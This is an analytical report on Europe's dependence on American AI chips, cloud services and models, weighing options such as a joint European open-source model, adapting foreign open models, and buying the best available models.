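Nvidia's software makes its chips hard to replace. Developers program the GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's own platform, which does not work with chips from its competitor AMD. Common AI tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow are optimized for CUDA. A data center operator that switches to AMD therefore has to adapt and test its software as well as buy new hardware.

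Google might become a stronger competitor to Nvidia, since it began supplying its TPUs to a few other companies in 2025. Google and AMD are also American, so they could protect European buyers from Nvidia's prices but not from an American export ban. The German company Q.ANT makes processors that calculate with light, and the Leibniz data center in Garching already uses them. These are coprocessors, which take over certain calculations from the main chips, so they do not yet replace GPUs.

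Europe has a strong position earlier in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest structures on advanced chips, and the German companies Zeiss and TRUMPF supply the machines' optics and lasers. EFI suggests that Europe could use this lead as leverage.

The threat would be credible because nobody can build new factories for the most advanced chips without these machines, but carrying it out would be much less attractive. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have, so the United States would feel the effect slowly. ASML's customers would suffer first, above all in Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made, and Europe needs those chips too. ASML also develops light sources in California, which gives Washington leverage over the company. Europe's position in chipmaking equipment may deter an American export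 ban, but it would not replace the chips if one came.

### American law in European data centers

American authorities can sometimes obtain data stored in Europe. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets them order a company under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad.

EFI's example of the problem is the Delos Cloud, a service for the German public sector run by a subsidiary of the software company SAP. In fall 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced that they would offer ChatGPT and other AI technologies to German authorities through Delos. The data would stay in the EU, under European data protection law. But Delos uses components of Microsoft's Azure cloud, so EFI concludes that the data are not safe from American authorities.

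That conclusion is right as a warning, but the size of the risk depends on who can access the data and which companies American courts can compel. The CLOUD Act applies to companies, not to software. If Delos runs the servers and Microsoft has no access to them, Microsoft has little to hand over. The protection is weaker if Microsoft can reach the data during maintenance, or if American courts decide that SAP's business in the United States makes it subject to their orders. Authorities can reduce the risk by encrypting stored data with keys that only they hold, but this doesn't protect questions while an AI model processes them, because the model normally needs them in readable form.

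Even if nobody ever requested any data, Delos would still depend on Microsoft for updates to its cloud. EFI recommends building the German administration's planned digital platform from modules, so that an authority can replace one supplier's component without replacing the whole system.

### The blocked email account

EFI's main example of political pressure is the case of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. EFI writes that Microsoft blocked his email account in May 2025 under pressure from the US government. Microsoft disputes part of this.

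President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan by executive order on February 6, 2025, according to *Life under sanctions*. In May, Quell (2025), citing court staff, reported for the Associated Press in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Khan may have lost the account before May.

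Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", and had never suspended its services to the ICC. It did not say who disconnected him. The court declined to comment, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

In February 2026, Microsoft manager Hugh Milward went further, telling the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the decision was the ICC's and not Microsoft's, according to the transcript, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Microsoft later apologized for an inaccuracy in the testimony and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, and returned to its 2025 wording.

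Nobody disputes that an official in Europe lost his account because of American sanctions, or that the court as a whole kept its services. Whether Microsoft itself blocked the account, under pressure from the US government or otherwise, is still disputed. heise online also reports that Microsoft's lawyers have since found a way to leave such decisions to customers, on the grounds that the company only provides a technical platform. This might help an institution with one sanctioned employee, but it would not help if the United States sanctioned the whole institution.

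Quell reported that British banks also blocked Khan's accounts. European companies can therefore feel bound by American sanctions, probably because they need access to the American market. Replacing Microsoft with a European provider would reduce the risk of a cutoff but might not remove it.

### The order of June 2026

A much broader case followed on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. The company saw no way to comply except to switch off both models for everyone.

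Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It objected that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners and that the episode was another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said Europe was "not a security risk," quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

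The US government lifted the controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The practical damage in Europe was probably small. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026), and so did its competitors' models. A company with contracts at two American providers could have switched within a day. But a second American contract helps only if the government targets a single provider. An order to all American developers would leave European users with only European and Chinese models.

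The order also weakens the usual reassurance from American companies. In February, Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally, since technology was one of its greatest exports. Four months later, the US government put security concerns ahead of that commercial interest and, without warning, stopped exports of a leading American product for 18 days.

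The United States has so far threatened Europe's chip supply but not cut it off. According to EFI, Trump said in November 2025 that he wanted to stop Nvidia from selling its newest GPU abroad. No general ban had followed by October 2026, when Nvidia expanded its business in Germany with the government's support.

### Germany's partnership with Nvidia

On October 19, 2026, the German government signed an agreement with Nvidia at an investment summit in Berlin. The economics ministry called it a memorandum of understanding and gave no details. Nvidia described a joint plan with Chancellor Merz and two ministries to develop "physical AI," which operates robots, machines and cars (Stanciuc, 2026, *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*).

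Nvidia also named four German start-ups it intends to invest in: Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace. The investments are part of a commitment of nearly $10 billion in Europe. Siemens and Nvidia agreed to work together on factories run with AI.

The partnership gives German companies capital and technical help in a field where they have valuable data and customers. It also ties them more closely to the supplier Germany already depends on most, because software that start-ups develop with Nvidia will probably use CUDA. And Nvidia cannot promise to deliver chips if the US government forbids it.

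Whether the partnership contradicts the goal of sovereignty depends on what else Germany does. EFI recommends accepting unavoidable dependencies for a time while working to reduce them, because waiting for European products would delay the use of AI. The partnership fits the first part of this advice, accepting dependencies for a time.

### European models

European developers have released several open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Sizes and developers in the table come from EFI.

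| Model | Developer | Parameters | Funding | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France) | up to 675 billion | mainly private, some public | Apache 2.0 |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion | public | Apache 2.0 |
| EuroLLM-9B | Utter, a project of several European universities | 9 billion | public | Apache 2.0 |
| Teuken-7B | OpenGPT-X, with two Fraunhofer institutes | 7 billion | public | Apache 2.0 for the commercial version |

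The Apache 2.0 license allows companies to use and change a model, including for commercial products. The developers of Apertus also published their training data and methods, and they left out data whose owners did not want it used. This makes Apertus much easier to examine than a model for which only the parameters are public. Germany's Aleph Alpha has developed a 7-billion-parameter model especially for German-speaking users, and the German open-source project SOOFI added the model Soofi S in 2026.

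Only Mistral Large 3 is similar in size to the leading commercial models, though size does not guarantee quality. EFI wrote in February that high-performance models come almost exclusively from American and Chinese companies, and this was still true in late 2026. The strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open ones came from China.

The small research models were not meant to compete with leading models. A model with 7 or 9 billion parameters is cheap to run and can be good enough to summarize a letter or sort applications, but it cannot replace a leading model for long programming tasks or difficult research.

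### A European open-source model

EFI wants European companies to build an open-source foundation model together. Governments would be permanent customers. The developers could not support themselves through license fees, because anyone could use the model for free.

No foreign government could withdraw such a model from Europe. Authorities could run it on their own servers, examine how its developers trained it and adapt it to their languages and laws. Companies could build specialized models on it without asking a competitor for permission.

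The difficulty is that the meaning of "competitive" changes every few months. Fox and colleagues expect a frontier training run at the end of 2028 to take at least 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, a gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would need about 12 years for this:

1.5 × 10²⁸ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 12 years

Even if the H100s were replaced with the same number of Rubin chips, each equal to about six H100s, training a frontier model would take two years. The H100s could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that Grok-3 passed in early 2025, in only a month. Europe can therefore train a useful model fairly easily, but a frontier model would need several gigafactories' worth of chips for a single project.

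Existing budgets also seem better suited to a useful model than a frontier one. In November 2025, 13 EU countries started a joint industrial AI program to develop new foundation models and specialized ones. Germany is contributing €1 billion, while Fox and colleagues estimate that a strategy that includes German frontier models would need public support in the low hundreds of billions.

Another risk is that developers will have less reason to improve the model if governments have to keep buying it whatever its quality. EFI warns that public use of European AI must not shield providers from competition. Governments could use the model and still preserve competition by renewing the contract only if each new version does well in tests against the best foreign open models.

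The companies would also have to cooperate. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which French and German businesses and politicians are promoting, led to 18 new partnerships in November 2025, but EFI notes doubts about how direct competitors can develop strategic technology together. Leading German companies could not agree on a joint bid for a gigafactory. Mistral already builds large open models, so a consortium would have to either include it or use public money to compete with Europe's most successful developer.

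### A bet on the next breakthrough

Europe could also try to develop the next generation of AI instead of catching up with the current one. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation, has started the Next Frontier AI initiative to promote a new generation of AI companies. EFI also recommends funding research of this kind.

Funding research into more efficient methods is attractive because Europe would not have to outspend the United States. If someone finds a method that needs a hundredth of the compute, the American lead in chips will matter less. German researchers publish enough good work on AI to make such a discovery possible, and supporting a few dozen teams would cost far less than a gigafactory.

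But nobody can plan a breakthrough, and Europe might not keep the benefits of one. Research results spread within weeks, and American companies could apply a more efficient method on far more chips or buy the start-up that developed it. Germany is already better at research than at turning research into products, so a policy that relies on another discovery doesn't address its main weakness unless the new companies also find capital and customers. Such a policy makes sense alongside other plans, but it wouldn't protect Europe if an American supplier became unavailable next year.

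### Adapting foreign open models

A much faster way is to download an open model from abroad and train it further for European purposes. For example, a hospital group could adapt a model to German medical records and run it in its own data center, so that no foreign company would receive the data and no government could switch the model off. Users of open models do not always have to accept much lower quality, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, briefly matched the best American model in February 2025.

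Adapting an existing model costs a small fraction of training it and leaves money for specialized data, where European industry has more to offer. The proposals from the Franco-German AI dialogue, which Fraunhofer led with the French institutes Inria and IMT, are consistent with this approach. More than a hundred companies and research organizations worked on the dialogue's report, which both governments received on April 17, 2026. Five of its seven chapters cover specific sectors: health, manufacturing, media, energy and food. According to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Franco-German AI Executives’ Dialogue* (2026), the proposals include dedicated language models for the energy industry and are meant to contribute to the joint European program for industrial AI.

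Relying on downloaded models would leave Europe dependent on foreign companies to keep publishing them. A downloaded model remains usable, but its successor may be closed or come with a restrictive license. Meta's license for its Llama 4 models, for instance, excludes companies based in the EU. Foreign developers also choose the training data. A Chinese model may avoid or distort political subjects, and a model could contain hidden flaws. Further training can correct some of these problems, but only if users notice them.

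### Buying the best

Europe could instead let others build the models. Milward argued for this approach before the Business and Trade Committee, saying that in earlier industrial revolutions the benefits often went to the economies that adopted a technology fastest rather than to its inventors. A country can adopt AI quickly at moderate cost, whereas copying the infrastructure and the models is expensive.

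Milward represents a company that sells AI services, but the argument is sound. A German machine builder gains more from the best available model than from a weaker German one. American and Chinese developers compete on price, and they bear the cost of models that fail. Merz argued similarly in Berlin when he urged Germany's mid-sized companies to adopt AI and use the data they already have.

The more successfully European companies use American models, the more they depend on them. Once a company has built its processes around one provider's model, it has to test everything again before it can switch, and the provider can raise prices. The EU's deficit with the United States in services, many of them digital, was already €148 billion in 2024, according to EFI. Buyers also cannot respond to another order like the one of June 2026 unless they prepare a replacement in advance.

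### How good a replacement has to be

Governments can combine these approaches, and EFI recommends elements of all of them. Advocates of the different approaches disagree about how far Europe's own models can safely lag behind the American frontier.

If a replacement only has to keep hospitals, authorities and power companies working during a cutoff, Europe needs little more than it already has. It could run adapted open models in data centers under European control and rehearse switching to them. The 200,000 H100-equivalents that Fox and colleagues recommend for critical uses in Germany would serve this purpose. Companies could keep buying the best American models for everything else.

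The digital association Bitkom considers this kind of protection insufficient. Its *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* argues that AI could match people at almost all intellectual tasks between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and that countries that control such systems could gain a lasting economic and military advantage. It cites the June order as an early sign. On this view, Germany needs to be able to develop AI itself, however fast the technology progresses.

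Bitkom's members would profit from the investment it demands, but its data on the speed of progress deserve attention. It cites the research organization METR, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, a model six months behind the frontier can handle tasks only a quarter as long. That gap makes no difference for translating official letters, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest models.

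By Bitkom's own figures, Germany is far from having such an ability. German AI start-ups received €13.2 billion in investment from 2013 to 2024, 2.8 percent of what the sector received in the United States. A European frontier model would therefore need either more public spending than any government has proposed or private investors who believe it can win customers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.
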